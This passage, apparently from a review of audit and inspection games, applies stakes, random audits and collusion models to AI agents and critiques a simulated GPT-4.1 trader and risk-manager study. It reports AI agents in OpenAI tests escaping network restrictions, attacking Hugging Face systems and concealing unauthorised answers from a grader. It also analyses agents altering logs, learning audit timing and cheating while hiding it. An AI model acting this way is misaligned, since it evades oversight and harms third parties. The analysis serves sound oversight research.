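Suppose the work costs half the payment and cheating saves 80 percent of that cost, so the firm gains 40 percent of the payment by cheating. If checks cover 10 percent of tasks, a firm that fails a check loses its whole stake, and reputation doesn't matter, the stake must be more than three times the payment to make cheating unprofitable. If the firm loses only half its stake, the stake must be twice as large. If it loses the whole stake and the damage to its reputation would also cost it twice the payment, a stake about equal to the payment is enough. If checks cover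 more than 40 percent of tasks, the firm needs no stake, because the risk of losing the payment already outweighs the saving.

When checks are rare, the formula in Shi and colleagues' paper does not support their remark that small stakes are enough once the reputation loss, measured in units of R, is at least δη. In the example, a reputation loss of 0.4 would meet their criterion, but at p = 0.1 the stake would still have to be more than 2.6 times the payment.

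A stake penalises the agent's owner and may not affect the agent itself. It works if the owner responds by retraining, restricting or replacing an agent that fails audits. A stake is useful when the owner and the validator are different firms, as when one company's agent places orders through another company's system. It is less useful to a trading desk that runs both the agent and the validator, because the desk would be paying the fine to itself.

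#### Later rounds

An agent that deals with the same validator many times can lose future opportunities if it fails an audit. Suppose honest trading earns the agent 0.2 per round on average, it discounts each round by 5 percent relative to the one before, and a failed audit excludes it for good. An excluded agent loses future earnings with a present value of 3.8. If a bad trade is worth 1 to the agent, auditing before execution deters it when the audits catch at least 21 percent of misreports.

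Dai and colleagues show how well audits can deter false reports when a planner cannot charge agents for what they receive. In each of T rounds, the planner gives a single item, such as a share of a non-profit organisation's computing resources, to one of K agents. Each agent reports how much the item is worth to it in that round. The planner cannot take the item back and doesn't know in advance how much the agents usually value such items. It can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, and it can use the result to treat that agent worse in later rounds.

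Dai and colleagues measure efficiency by regret, the total value lost because the item did not always go to the agent that valued it most. If the planner audits every winner with the same fixed probability, it can reduce regret only by running proportionally more audits. Under their adaptive mechanism, regret stays below a limit proportional to K², however many rounds there are, and the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T. The punishment depends on an estimate of how often each agent would win if everyone were truthful. Agents might distort their reports to bias that estimate, so the mechanism lets them flag estimates they consider wrong, and Dai and colleagues prove that doing so is in the agents' interest.

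A simpler case with one agent shows why so few audits can be enough. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1, and each later round is worth 0.2 to it. The planner may audit after each round, and excludes the agent for good if an audit finds a lie. Early on, the agent has so much to lose that a small chance of an audit deters it. The chance has to rise as the end approaches, but the planner still makes only about 27 audits on average over 1,000 rounds and 39 over 10,000. In the last five rounds, no audit can deter the agent because it has too little left to lose.

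This kind of punishment works only on an agent that takes later rounds into account. A language model that starts each task afresh and has been trained on single tasks may not do so. Bańka and Chudziak's protocol does not use this kind of punishment.

### When the agent has nothing to lose

If L is zero, the condition requires p ≥ 1, so misreporting is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Audits then block the bad proposals they catch but don't deter misreporting. If 2 percent of proposals are bad and p is 0.3, audits block 0.6 percent of all proposals, and bad proposals making up 1.4 percent of the total get through. Lowering that 1.4 percent to 0.1 percent by blocking alone would require catching 95 percent of misreports.

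The result is worse if the trader adapts. Because it faces no penalty when a bad trade is caught, it has no reason to keep bad trades to 2 percent of its proposals. If 10 percent were bad, 7 percent of all proposals would be bad trades that are approved. If it could also resubmit rejected trades, a bad trade would have a 91 percent chance of approval within two attempts and 97 percent within three.

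A validator that cannot punish could instead pay the agent for admitting that it has no acceptable proposal. If this earns the agent an amount h, misreporting doesn't pay when

p ≥ (V − h)/(V + L).

With V = 1, L = 0 and p = 0.3, a payment of 0.7 is enough. The payment must also be less than an honest trade is worth, or the agent will stop looking for honest trades.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) applies this idea to training. It models an agent that can cheat, conceal its cheating, or report that it cannot do a task. In its example, 30 percent of tasks have no solution. Once there is a penalty, the agent works honestly on the solvable tasks but learns to cheat on the others and conceal it. It reports the unsolvable tasks only if the reward for doing so is above a threshold. A simulation with a standard learning algorithm gave the same outcomes, but only when the agent knew which tasks had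 a solution.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose another way to discipline an AI system that the user cannot punish. The user runs the task in a test environment and prevents the system from knowing whether a run is a test. A system that misbehaves whenever it can will reveal itself in testing. One that behaves well to pass the tests must also behave well on the real task, because it cannot tell the two apart. The method depends on making the tests realistic enough, which is harder if the system can look up facts about the outside world.

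### When the agent can hide the evidence

The conditions so far assume that the validator controls p, but an agent that can edit logs or disguise its actions can lower p itself. Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to spend on concealment. The provider, the company that runs the agent, commits to choosing an evaluator at random and sets the size of the penalties.

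Researchers have found that rare random audits can make every type of agent prefer the authorised action if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out before acting whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be greater than losing the reward for the task.

The trading example shows why deterrence depends on evidence surviving. With V = 1 and p = 0.3, a penalty of 2.3 deters the trader. If the trader can cut the chance of detection to 3 percent by spending 0.1 on altering records, the penalty must be 29. If the same 0.1 removes the evidence completely, the trader earns 0.9 from every bad trade, and no penalty or audit probability is a deterrent. The desk would then have to protect the records, make concealment more expensive, or reduce the gain from bad trades.

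A trader that knows in advance when audits will happen can avoid the penalty. Suppose it can pay 0.2 to learn whether the risk manager will audit its next proposal, and submits a bad trade only when no audit is coming. It gains 1 from each such trade, so buying the information is profitable unless the risk manager audits at least 80 percent of proposals. Raising L doesn't help, because the trader never submits a bad trade that will be audited. Gans and Holden prove that there is a minimum audit probability of this kind whenever the agent can buy such information. A policy of rare audits and severe penalties is therefore the most vulnerable to advance knowledge.

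More auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to find. It deters some agents but gives those that continue a stronger reason to conceal what they do. As auditing increases, audits can therefore catch a smaller share of violations, and the harm to third parties from each remaining violator can rise. A desk that audits more and catches fewer misreports can't tell from that alone whether its traders are misreporting less or hiding it better.

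Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had done so and attacked more systems to look for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents had inferred an audit probability from a public description of the test, and they responded to it largely with concealment.

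In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the penalty was too small and the audit draw came too early. OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, so the agents could gain by learning about it. They expected nothing worse than disqualification, which would take away only their credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed with each other had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so an agent that stopped would have earned nothing either. A forbidden attempt could therefore leave an agent no worse off than stopping. This is the case L = 0, which can arise even when a rule nominally carries a penalty.

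Some agents believed that they had already been disqualified and so had nothing to lose by continuing. A trader that has failed one audit and expects to be excluded likewise has nothing to lose for the rest of the day. Gans and Holden propose a separate penalty for continuing after a breach, which the provider can make as large as necessary, as long as it is hard enough for the agent to continue without leaving evidence.

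## Theory: why the validator would keep checking

The break-even condition is based on a fixed audit probability. But a risk manager who isn't committed to that probability is tempted to stop auditing once the trader is honest, which makes misreporting profitable again.

Game theorists call this the inspection game, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) is a standard survey of it. The political scientist George Tsebelis called the mistake of overlooking the other side's response the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Crusoe, alone on his island, could treat every risk as a fact of nature, but a driver can't treat the chance of being caught speeding that way, because the police respond to how much people speed.

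### The inspection game

Suppose an audit covers all four claims and never errs, so that p equals q. Let a be what an audit costs the risk manager, and g what it gains by catching a misreport, mainly by avoiding the loss on a bad trade. If a share m of proposals are misreports, an audit gains mg on average, so auditing is worthwhile only when

m ≥ a/g.

With a = 1 and g = 20, the threshold is 5 percent.

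Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the risk manager always audited, the trader would always tell the truth, and the audits would waste money. If it never audited, the trader would misreport at every opportunity, and auditing would become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The trader is indifferent when the risk manager audits with probability q = V/(V + L), and the risk manager is indifferent when the trader misreports with probability m = a/g. With V = 1, L = 2 and a/g = 0.05, the risk manager audits a third of proposals and the trader misreports in 5 percent of them.

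Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the desk raises the penalty L from 2 to 9, the audit rate falls from 33 to 10 percent, while misreporting stays at 5 percent. More bad trades then get through, because audits catch only 5 of the 50 misreports in 1,000 proposals, down from about 17.

To reduce misreporting, the desk has to lower the cost of an audit or raise the value of catching a misreport. Halving the cost halves the misreport rate to 2.5 percent. If audits cost the same but miss half of all misreports, the rate doubles to 10 percent. If only 2 percent of proposals offer an opportunity to misreport, the risk manager never audits, because an audit would gain at most 0.4 and cost 1.

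*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same result for citizens and police inspectors, then models people who copy their more successful peers instead of calculating. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates either crime or law-abiding behaviour, and high penalties make crime the more likely of the two to disappear. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, while intermediate ones work worst. A population of imitators has little in common with one trader facing one risk manager, but the model shows that the penalty's lack of effect depends on how the two sides adjust.

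### What commitment changes

Now suppose a program audits 34 percent of proposals at random, whatever its recent audits have found. This is just above the one-third threshold, so the trader loses by misreporting and stops, but the program keeps auditing at the same rate.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a general version of this result, which it traces to the mathematician Michael Maschler. An inspector commits to a random inspection rate, using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds others can verify. The inspector can use the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the other side now obeys the rules. At exactly that rate, obeying and cheating are equally profitable, so a real validator should audit slightly more often.

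The table compares the outcomes for 1,000 proposals if each audit costs 1 and each executed bad trade costs the desk 20.

| Validator | Penalty L | Audits | Misreports | Bad trades executed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free to choose | 2 | 333 | 50 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Free to choose | 9 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Committed to 34% | 2 | 340 | 0 | 0 | 340 |
| Committed to 11% | 9 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

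The harsher penalty cuts the desk's total cost by two-thirds with commitment but saves nothing without it, because the extra bad trades then cost as much as the desk saves on audits. Becker's idea of replacing frequent inspections with heavier penalties therefore depends on the inspector continuing to inspect.

Commitment can also cost more than it saves. If only 1 percent of proposals could be bad trades, the desk would lose 200 per 1,000 proposals by never auditing, but would spend 340 on audits at the lower penalty.

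A fixed audit rate takes one line of code to set, but it is a commitment only if nobody changes it. A validator that keeps learning from the costs and results of its audits may also drift back to the outcome expected without a commitment, which is a risk when a solver and an auditor are trained together.

### Making the commitment believable

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator let manufacturers certify more and more of their own work to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on insufficient oversight. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a principal who repeatedly decides whether to approve resources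 for an agent. In this model, a highly trusted agent makes only a partial effort and faces random inspections.

Wagner and Knoepfle show why random inspections are hard to sustain on trust alone. If no inspection takes place today, the agent cannot tell whether the random draw didn't call for one or the inspector skipped it to save money. In their model, an inspector that cannot commit to random inspections does at least as well by inspecting on a predictable schedule, because the agent can see when an inspection is missed and responds by no longer complying. Predictability is tolerable in the model because violations tend to last until the next inspection. A trading desk can't rely on this, since a trader that knew the schedule would misreport between audits. The desk therefore needs random audits and some way to prove that it carries them out.

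#### Public randomness and logs

One solution is a random draw that both sides can see. The desk's program could record a digital fingerprint of each proposal, wait for the next number from a public random-number service, and combine the two using a fixed formula. It would audit the proposal if the result fell in the lowest 34 percent of the formula's range. The trader cannot predict the draw, and anyone with the log can work out afterwards which proposals the program should have audited. Wagner and Knoepfle note that inspectors rarely use such devices because they can be cumbersome, but software makes them easier to use. Their alternatives are to bring in third parties, to separate those who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and to publish verifiable inspection records.

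Even a simple count of audits can help show whether the desk has cut back. At an audit rate of 34 percent, 1,000 proposals should produce about 310 to 370 audits 95 percent of the time, so a log with only 250 would be strong evidence that it had.

*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) studies a principal who cannot commit to an audit frequency. In its model, the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and so knows less about whether an audit is worthwhile.

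#### Planted false proposals

A log can record that an audit took place but not whether the validator looked carefully. When all traders are honest, a validator that passes everything unread produces the same results as a careful one. The desk can tell the two validators apart by planting proposals it knows to be false.

Suppose the validator gains 1 unit by skipping a check, and one audit in 50 contains a planted falsehood. Checking is worthwhile if the validator loses more than 50 units for missing a planted case. The desk can use planted cases to estimate how often the validator catches real misreports. If it finds 90 out of 100, its detection rate is about 90 percent, give or take 6 percentage points. The estimate is only reliable if the planted cases resemble real misreports and the validator can't recognise them. A separate control must cancel any planted order that the validator approves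 by mistake.

### Rollup validators

The inspection game also arises on blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers. Because computing on a blockchain is slow and expensive, a system called a rollup does the computing elsewhere and posts the results to the blockchain. In an optimistic rollup, a result becomes final unless a validator challenges it within a set period. A single validator that checks can stop a false result, but checking costs money and nearly all results are correct.

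Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model an asserter, which posts results, and a checker. The asserter puts down a deposit R and gains U if a false claim goes through. Checking costs C. The checker receives the deposit if it catches a false claim and loses an amount W if it lets one through unchecked. In equilibrium,

false claim rate = C/(R + W), and checking rate = U/(R + U).

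These are the trading desk's formulas with different payoffs. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the asserter could steal the rollup's $1 billion with a false claim, the asserter's deposit is $1 million, and the checker's is $100,000. About one in 1.1 million claims is false, and the checker checks 99.9 percent of claims, so roughly one claim in 1.1 billion is both false and unchecked. False claims are so much rarer than on the trading desk because catching one is worth over a million times the cost of a check, compared with 20 times for the risk manager.

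A larger penalty reduces false claims here, because the checker receives the forfeited deposit, but it also makes checking less frequent. Raising the deposit to $10 million cuts false claims by almost 90 percent, but the checker skips 1 percent of claims instead of 0.1 percent. The chance that a claim is both false and unchecked rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.98 in a billion, and falls only if the deposit grows beyond $10 million.

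#### Adding validators

More validators make the rollup less secure in this model, because each one knows that another may do the checking, and those that catch a false claim share the reward.

| Validators | Chance that each one checks | Average checks per claim | False claims per million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.2 | 5.3 |

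Although the chance that at least one validator checks is 99.9 percent in every row, a system with 12 validators makes five times as many checks as a system with one and lets through almost six times as many false claims. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend using as few validators as possible, while allowing for some to be offline. If two of the 12 drop out unexpectedly, the chance that nobody checks rises only from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent, whereas with a single validator, nobody checks if it fails.

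Shi and Joo (2025) propose *Operator*, a protocol for checking the work of AI agents. They offer the opposite rule of thumb, that more verifiers probably make a system safer, but they do not model how one verifier's effort depends on the others'. In their protocol, a challenge is profitable if the deposit at stake exceeds the cost of the challenge divided by the estimated chance of an error. If a challenge costs 1 and one result in 1,000 is wrong, the deposit must exceed 1,000, and the required deposit grows without limit as errors become rarer. Shi and Joo therefore propose paying some challengers to investigate even when they expect no profit.

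#### Remedies

Mamageishvili and Felten consider having the system's designer post false claims on purpose. If these make up more than one claim in 1.1 million, checking is always worthwhile, even when every real asserter is honest. The designer forfeits a $1 million deposit on each one, an average of about 91 cents per claim made.

Their other main proposal, a random "attention challenge", makes each validator prove that it did the computation.

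1. The asserter publishes the task and a random puzzle, but not yet the result.
2. Each validator computes the result and combines it with the puzzle and its own secret key. If the output is below a set threshold, the validator must post a response.
3. The asserter reveals the result and can accuse any validator that responded wrongly, which then loses its deposit.

A validator that skips the computation can't tell whether it has to respond. If the system pays $100 for each correct response and requires one on about 1 percent of claims, the payments average about $1 per claim, which roughly covers the $1 cost of each check, leaving aside the costs of posting and of tying up the deposit. Every validator then checks every claim, so 12 validators cost about $12 per claim. A trading desk could do something similar by having the validator return the risk figure it recomputed instead of just "pass",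 and comparing a few of these figures with its own.

Inviting outsiders to challenge results may add little. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model with one validator that has a deposit and one outsider that has none, the outsider never checks, because the validator finds most false claims anyway.

### What public audit results add

If audit results are public, a failure can affect how others treat the agent later. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage. A provider that fails an audit loses part of its deposit and drops to a lower-paid probation tier. Code on a blockchain applies both penalties automatically, so nobody can waive them.

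Honest service is the provider's best choice when

λS + δΦ ≥ Γ/p.

Here λS is the part of its deposit that the validator loses if it fails an audit, Φ is the future income it also loses, δ discounts that income, and p is the audit probability. Γ is the gain from the most tempting way to cheat, divided by how much it raises the chance of failing an audit.

In Qazi's example, Γ is 20, the deposit cannot exceed 10, δ is 0.95, and audits happen every period. Providers in good standing must then earn about 10.5 more per period than those on probation. With audits in only half the periods, the gap would have to be about 31.6. Reputation replaces part of the deposit but makes the service expensive, because a provider in good standing earns about 24 per period for work that costs it 10.

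If cheating doesn't raise the chance of failing an audit, neither deposits nor this kind of reputation can deter it. A provider can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name, unless doing so is worse for it than probation. The owner of an AI agent could easily start another copy, so the agent's record should be tied to the owner.

Automatic punishment also leaves open whether the auditors do their work, because Qazi assumes that they report truthfully. Periods without an audit count as passes in the model, so an unaudited agent can have a perfect record. A public record should therefore show how many audits an agent has faced and how many it has passed.

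### Collusion

The trader may pay the validator to report a pass. Once an audit has found a false claim, the trader stands to lose the trade, worth V, and to pay the penalty L, so it would pay up to V + L to suppress the result. With V = 1, that is 3 when L = 2 and 10 when L = 9. Harsher penalties therefore make larger bribes worthwhile. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) extends the inspection game to include a client and an official who may collude, and finds that harsher penalties on clients can increase corruption.

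A validator is harder to bribe if it has a well-paid position to lose. *Distributed ledgers and the governance of money* (Auer, Monnet and Shin, 2021) shows that validators of a shared payment record must earn more than their costs, or they will shirk or accept bribes. If validators value future income highly, one well-paid validator is best. Otherwise, keeping a single validator honest is too expensive, and the best design uses several validators who vote and makes transactions smaller so that bribery is less attractive.

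This can reverse the advantage of harsh penalties. Suppose bribery is discovered one time in five, the validator then loses its job, and it discounts its pay by 1 percent from one proposal to the next. It must earn about 0.15 per proposal above its costs to resist a bribe of 3, and about 0.51 to resist a bribe of 10. Including this extra pay and the cost of audits, the desk pays about 490 per 1,000 proposals with a penalty of 2 and about 615 with a penalty of 9.

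Bribery is unnecessary if the same party controls both the proposer and the checker. A rollup asserter that also runs the checker could post a false claim, challenge it itself and get its deposit back, delaying the system at no cost. The usual defence is to destroy part of the forfeited deposit, but this also reduces the reward for honest checkers. In the rollup example with one checker, destroying half the deposit would raise the false claim rate from one in 1.1 million to one in 600,000.

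### What "independent" has to mean

A validator is independent of the trader only if its incentives, information and errors are separate from the trader's. Belonging to a different company does not guarantee this.

A validator has separate incentives if it gains nothing from approving a bad trade. If the risk manager receives a bonus of 10 for each approved trade, catching a bad one is worth 10 to it instead of 20, because it forfeits the bonus, and the equilibrium misreport rate doubles to 10 percent. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest when the firms they audit pay them.

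Separate information means the validator gets its facts from a source the trader can't edit. It also matters between validators, because two honest validators that read the same outdated file will make the same mistake.

Errors matter most when a desk adds a second validator as a safeguard. Suppose each validator misses 10 percent of false claims. Both will miss 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, 5.5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10 percent if they always miss the same claims, in which case the second validator adds nothing. Shi and Joo therefore require verifiers that don't share assumptions that would hide an error. Two validators built on the same language model may well fail this requirement, and experiments in which related models judge each other offer some evidence on how often that happens.

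Counting validators doesn't show that they are independent either. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, prove that if creating identities is free, one party can create enough to satisfy any rule that only counts supporters. Their solution is to require a deposit for each identity, which makes fake validators expensive but doesn't stop real ones from making the same mistakes.

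A desk can measure shared errors by giving the same planted cases to both validators. If each misses 20 out of 200 and their errors are unrelated, both should miss about 2 of the same cases. If both miss the same 15, the second validator catches only a quarter of what the first one misses.

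## A simulated trader and risk manager: design, results and limits

Bańka and Chudziak tested their protocol in a simulation with two AI agents, a trader and a risk manager. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In each episode, the trader proposed one trade, and the risk manager approved or rejected it. Bańka and Chudziak ran 200 episodes with each of five random seeds, for a total of 1,000 episodes per setting.

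About half of the episodes were borderline, meaning the trade complied with the rules but brought the desk within 8 percent of a limit.

In the baseline setting, the trader gained 1 (V) from an approved bad trade and lost 2 (L) if it failed an audit. Each audit covered all four claims. Bańka and Chudziak varied the audit probability, the incentives and the audit budget. For comparison, they ran a silent trader that submitted proposals without justification.

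### Results for audit probability

When the trader supplied claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of borderline proposals at every audit probability from 0 to 1. When the trader was silent, the approval rate fell from about 9 percent to zero as the audit probability rose. The table gives average welfare (the two agents' combined payoff) per borderline episode.

| Audit probability q | With claims | Without claims | Difference |
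|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

Claims raised welfare by at least 1.40 at every audit probability, while going from no audits to constant audits lowered it by 0.10. Welfare was highest when the trader supplied claims and the risk manager checked few or none of them.

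The difference in the last column grows with q only because more auditing lowers welfare more when the trader is silent, not because audits make claims more valuable. Welfare without claims falls by 0.31 as the silent trader loses its few approvals and the system pays for audits of proposals that the risk manager then rejects.

The bottom row also gives a rough estimate of the overhead of an audit in the simulation. With q at 1, the risk manager audits every silent proposal and approves none, so the loss of 0.07 is probably the overhead of a single audit. The same overhead would explain most of the 0.10 decline for the trader with claims. Penalties and lost trades would account for the other 0.03.

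These figures can't show whether audits do more good than harm, because every borderline trade in these episodes was compliant. An audit had no bad trade to stop, so it could only reduce welfare. Any benefit would come from the other half of the episodes, which the welfare table leaves out.

### What the design settled in advance

The silent trader's approval rate was low largely because of the gating rule. A more flexible risk manager might have approved many of the same proposals.

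The high approval rate with claims also does not show whether the claims help the risk manager tell good trades from bad ones. A risk manager that approved every completed form without reading it would have approved all the borderline proposals, and every approval would have been correct. To test this, the simulation would need similar trades just over the limit, at 101 or 105 instead of 96. The difference in approval rates between the two groups would measure how well the risk manager separates them.

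GPT-4.1, acting as the trader, supplied four claims that satisfied the risk manager in nearly every borderline case, though the design did not guarantee that the model would fill in the form properly. Even when the risk manager checked every claim, it approved more than 96 percent of these trades, so fewer than 4 percent can have failed an audit. A language model can evidently describe a compliant trade in this format with few mistakes, which a working system would need.

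### Did the audits deter lying?

Bańka and Chudziak argue that audits disciplined the trader even when it had an incentive to lie. To test this, they kept the audit probability at 0.3 and varied V and L. The table lists their results alongside the detection probability needed to make misreporting unprofitable. Because the risk manager audits 30 percent of proposals, the actual detection probability cannot exceed 0.3 in any row.

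| Setting | V | L | Detection needed | Failed audits | Bad approval rate | Borderline approvals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |

Only strict punishment meets the condition. Even if audits catch every false claim they check, a misreport earns the trader an average of 0.10 in the baseline and 1.10 under high temptation, but loses it 0.50 under strict punishment. The baseline is a weak test because a slightly cautious trader might not misreport for a gain of only 0.10. Under high temptation, though, a trader that cared about its payoff should have misreported at every opportunity. If 100 of its 1,000 proposals had been bad trades with false claims, about 70 would have got through, and about 7 percent of approvals would have been bad.

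The reported rate of 0.4 percent amounts to between two and four trades, depending on how many proposals the risk manager approved outside the borderline group. The baseline rate of 0.2 percent amounts to one or two trades. Under strict punishment the reported rate was zero, but the true rate could be as high as about half a percent, so the experiment is too small to rank the three settings by safety.

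The results for audit probability, q, are similar. With V at 1 and L at 2, the trader should misreport when q is 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and stop when q is 0.5 or more. Bańka and Chudziak report a bad approval rate below 1 percent throughout this range, even with no audits. They acknowledge finding no sharp audit threshold and attribute the main effect to the risk manager having claims it could verify.

#### What a failed audit means

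One audit in five failed in the baseline. By Bańka and Chudziak's account, an audit fails if any checked claim "violates a constraint or consistency check", so a trader would fail even for truthfully reporting that its trade exceeds the risk limit. The failure rate therefore combines false claims with truthful reports of violations, and doesn't show how often the audits caught the trader lying.

The reported 20 percent failure rate is almost certainly a share of audits, not of all proposals. Audits covered 30 percent of proposals, and about half of the audited proposals were borderline cases that rarely failed, so failed audits could make up at most about 17 percent of all proposals.

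Few of the failed audits can have caught lies that would otherwise have worked. In the baseline, the risk manager audited about 300 of 1,000 proposals, and about 60 failed. Because the audits were random, about 140 of the 700 unaudited proposals should have had the same defects. If all 140 had been bad trades presented as compliant, the risk manager would have approved them, and about 15 percent of its approvals would have been bad. The actual figure was 0.2 percent. Either something other than an audit stopped nearly all of these proposals, or the trades were within the limits and only a claim about them was wrong.

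#### Other explanations for the low rate

The trader may have been honest. If it admitted when a trade exceeded a limit, the trade would fail any audit, and the gating rule would reject it even without one. This would explain the many failed audits, the few bad approvals and the weak response to V and L, even if the audits had no deterrent effect.

The gating rule could also have contributed more to the results, depending on where the risk manager got its figures. If it received some of the desk's figures directly from the simulation, a false claim by the trader could not have got a bad trade past the rule. If all its figures came from the trader, the rule could filter out bad trades only when the trader reported them truthfully.

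The third possibility is that the trader had few chances to cheat. It had no reason to lie in the borderline half, where the truth was enough to win approval. Some of the remaining trades may have been well within the limits. The results tables don't give the number of rule-breaking trades the trader could have proposed, so readers can't work out how often it passed up a chance to cheat.

In another reading of the high-temptation result, Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a strategic trader may have reported its claims more conservatively to avoid detectable inconsistencies, which would keep the number of failed audits from rising. That is possible, but a trader that ignored the incentives would also have failed 20 percent of its audits in both settings. Their evidence that strict punishment made the trader more compliant is a drop in the failure rate from 20 to 17 percent, or about nine audits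 in 300, which chance could easily produce.

The most useful comparison would be of the trader's behaviour under high temptation with and without audits. Bańka and Chudziak write that deception was higher without audits in this setting, but neither of their results tables gives a figure for it. The incentive results all come from runs with q at 0.3, and the runs without audits in the welfare table used the baseline incentives.

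#### Whether language models respond to such incentives

Other experiments give reason to doubt that a language model would react to V, L and q as the theory assumes. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models almost always chose the most profitable report when each option came with its expected payoff. When they had to work out the best option from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it was the best option. A trader that knew only the penalty and the chance of an audit would also have to work out the best option itself.

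Different models also behave differently under the same incentives. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two models bid in a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it optimal to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but was exact only once. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, so the difference would not have been visible from the outcome alone.

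Honesty was the first model's most profitable strategy in the auction, so its truthful reports don't show that it was honest by habit. The auction does show that rewarding the truth doesn't guarantee truthful reports from every model. Similarly, a low bad approval rate with GPT-4.1 may not carry over to a trader built on another model.

### The result for the audit budget

In Bańka and Chudziak's simulation, checking one claim per audit seemed to work as well as checking all four. With q still at 0.3, the bad approval rate was 0.6 percent with one claim checked, 1.2 percent with two and 1.0 percent with four. The risk manager approved 98 or 99 percent of borderline proposals in all three cases. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to deterrence, arguing that the prospect of a spot check on one claim is enough to keep the whole justification honest.

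The audit failure rate casts doubt on this explanation. It was 26 percent when the risk manager checked four claims and 22 percent when it checked two, but zero when it checked one. If the trader behaves the same at every budget and the risk manager draws claims at random, we would expect the following.

| Share of audits that fail | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted if each faulty proposal has one faulty claim | 6.5% | 13% | 26% |
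| Predicted if each faulty proposal has two faulty claims | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| Reported | 0% | 22% | 26% |

Bańka and Chudziak note that a one-claim audit can fail only when the single claim it draws is faulty. That explains a lower failure rate, but not zero failures. At least 6.5 percent of the approximately 300 one-claim audits, or about 20, should have failed, and the probability of seeing none by chance is about two in a billion. If each proposal had two faulty claims, an assumption that fits the two-claim result very well, about 39 one-claim audits should have failed.

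One possible cause is that the trader stopped making faulty claims when it faced one-claim audits. This would be odd, because these audits are the weakest of the three. A trader that responds to the risk of detection should misreport more when the budget falls, and one that doesn't know the budget should behave as before.

The checks might also compare claims with each other, for example a declared hedge with the reported net delta. An audit of a single claim would then have nothing to compare, so it could never fail. But if the mismatch always involved the same two claims, a random draw of two would include both only one time in six, so about 4 percent of two-claim audits would fail instead of 22 percent. This explanation works only if most pairs of claims in a faulty proposal contradict each other.

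A more mundane possibility is that the draw was not random. The program may have always checked the claims in the same order, or restarted its random-number generator from the same seed before each draw. If the first claim on its list was never faulty and the second usually was, the failure rates would be close to the reported ones. The one-claim runs would then provide no evidence about random spot checks, because the risk manager would have checked the same sound claim every time. Bańka and Chudziak published their prompts, seeds and evaluation code, so anyone can test this by recording which claim each audit draws.

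The one-claim audits caught nothing, and the bad approval rate was no higher than with full audits. This could mean that deterrence worked or that the audits made no difference. The runs without audits favour the second explanation, since their bad approval rate was also below 1 percent.

The differences between the budgets are too small to interpret. The full-audit run and the baseline run in the incentive test appear to have had the same settings, yet 26 percent of audits failed in one and 20 percent in the other, and the bad approval rates were 1.0 and 0.2 percent. These two runs seem to have differed from each other by more than the three incentive settings did.

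### Limits that Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge

Each episode was a single encounter, so the trader had no reputation to protect. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that in repeated dealings the risk manager could lower the audit probability towards zero as a trader builds a record of truthful claims. This would save money, but the record has to be worth more to the trader than the gain from a bad trade. Otherwise a patient trader could earn the lower audit rate with honest proposals and then exploit it.

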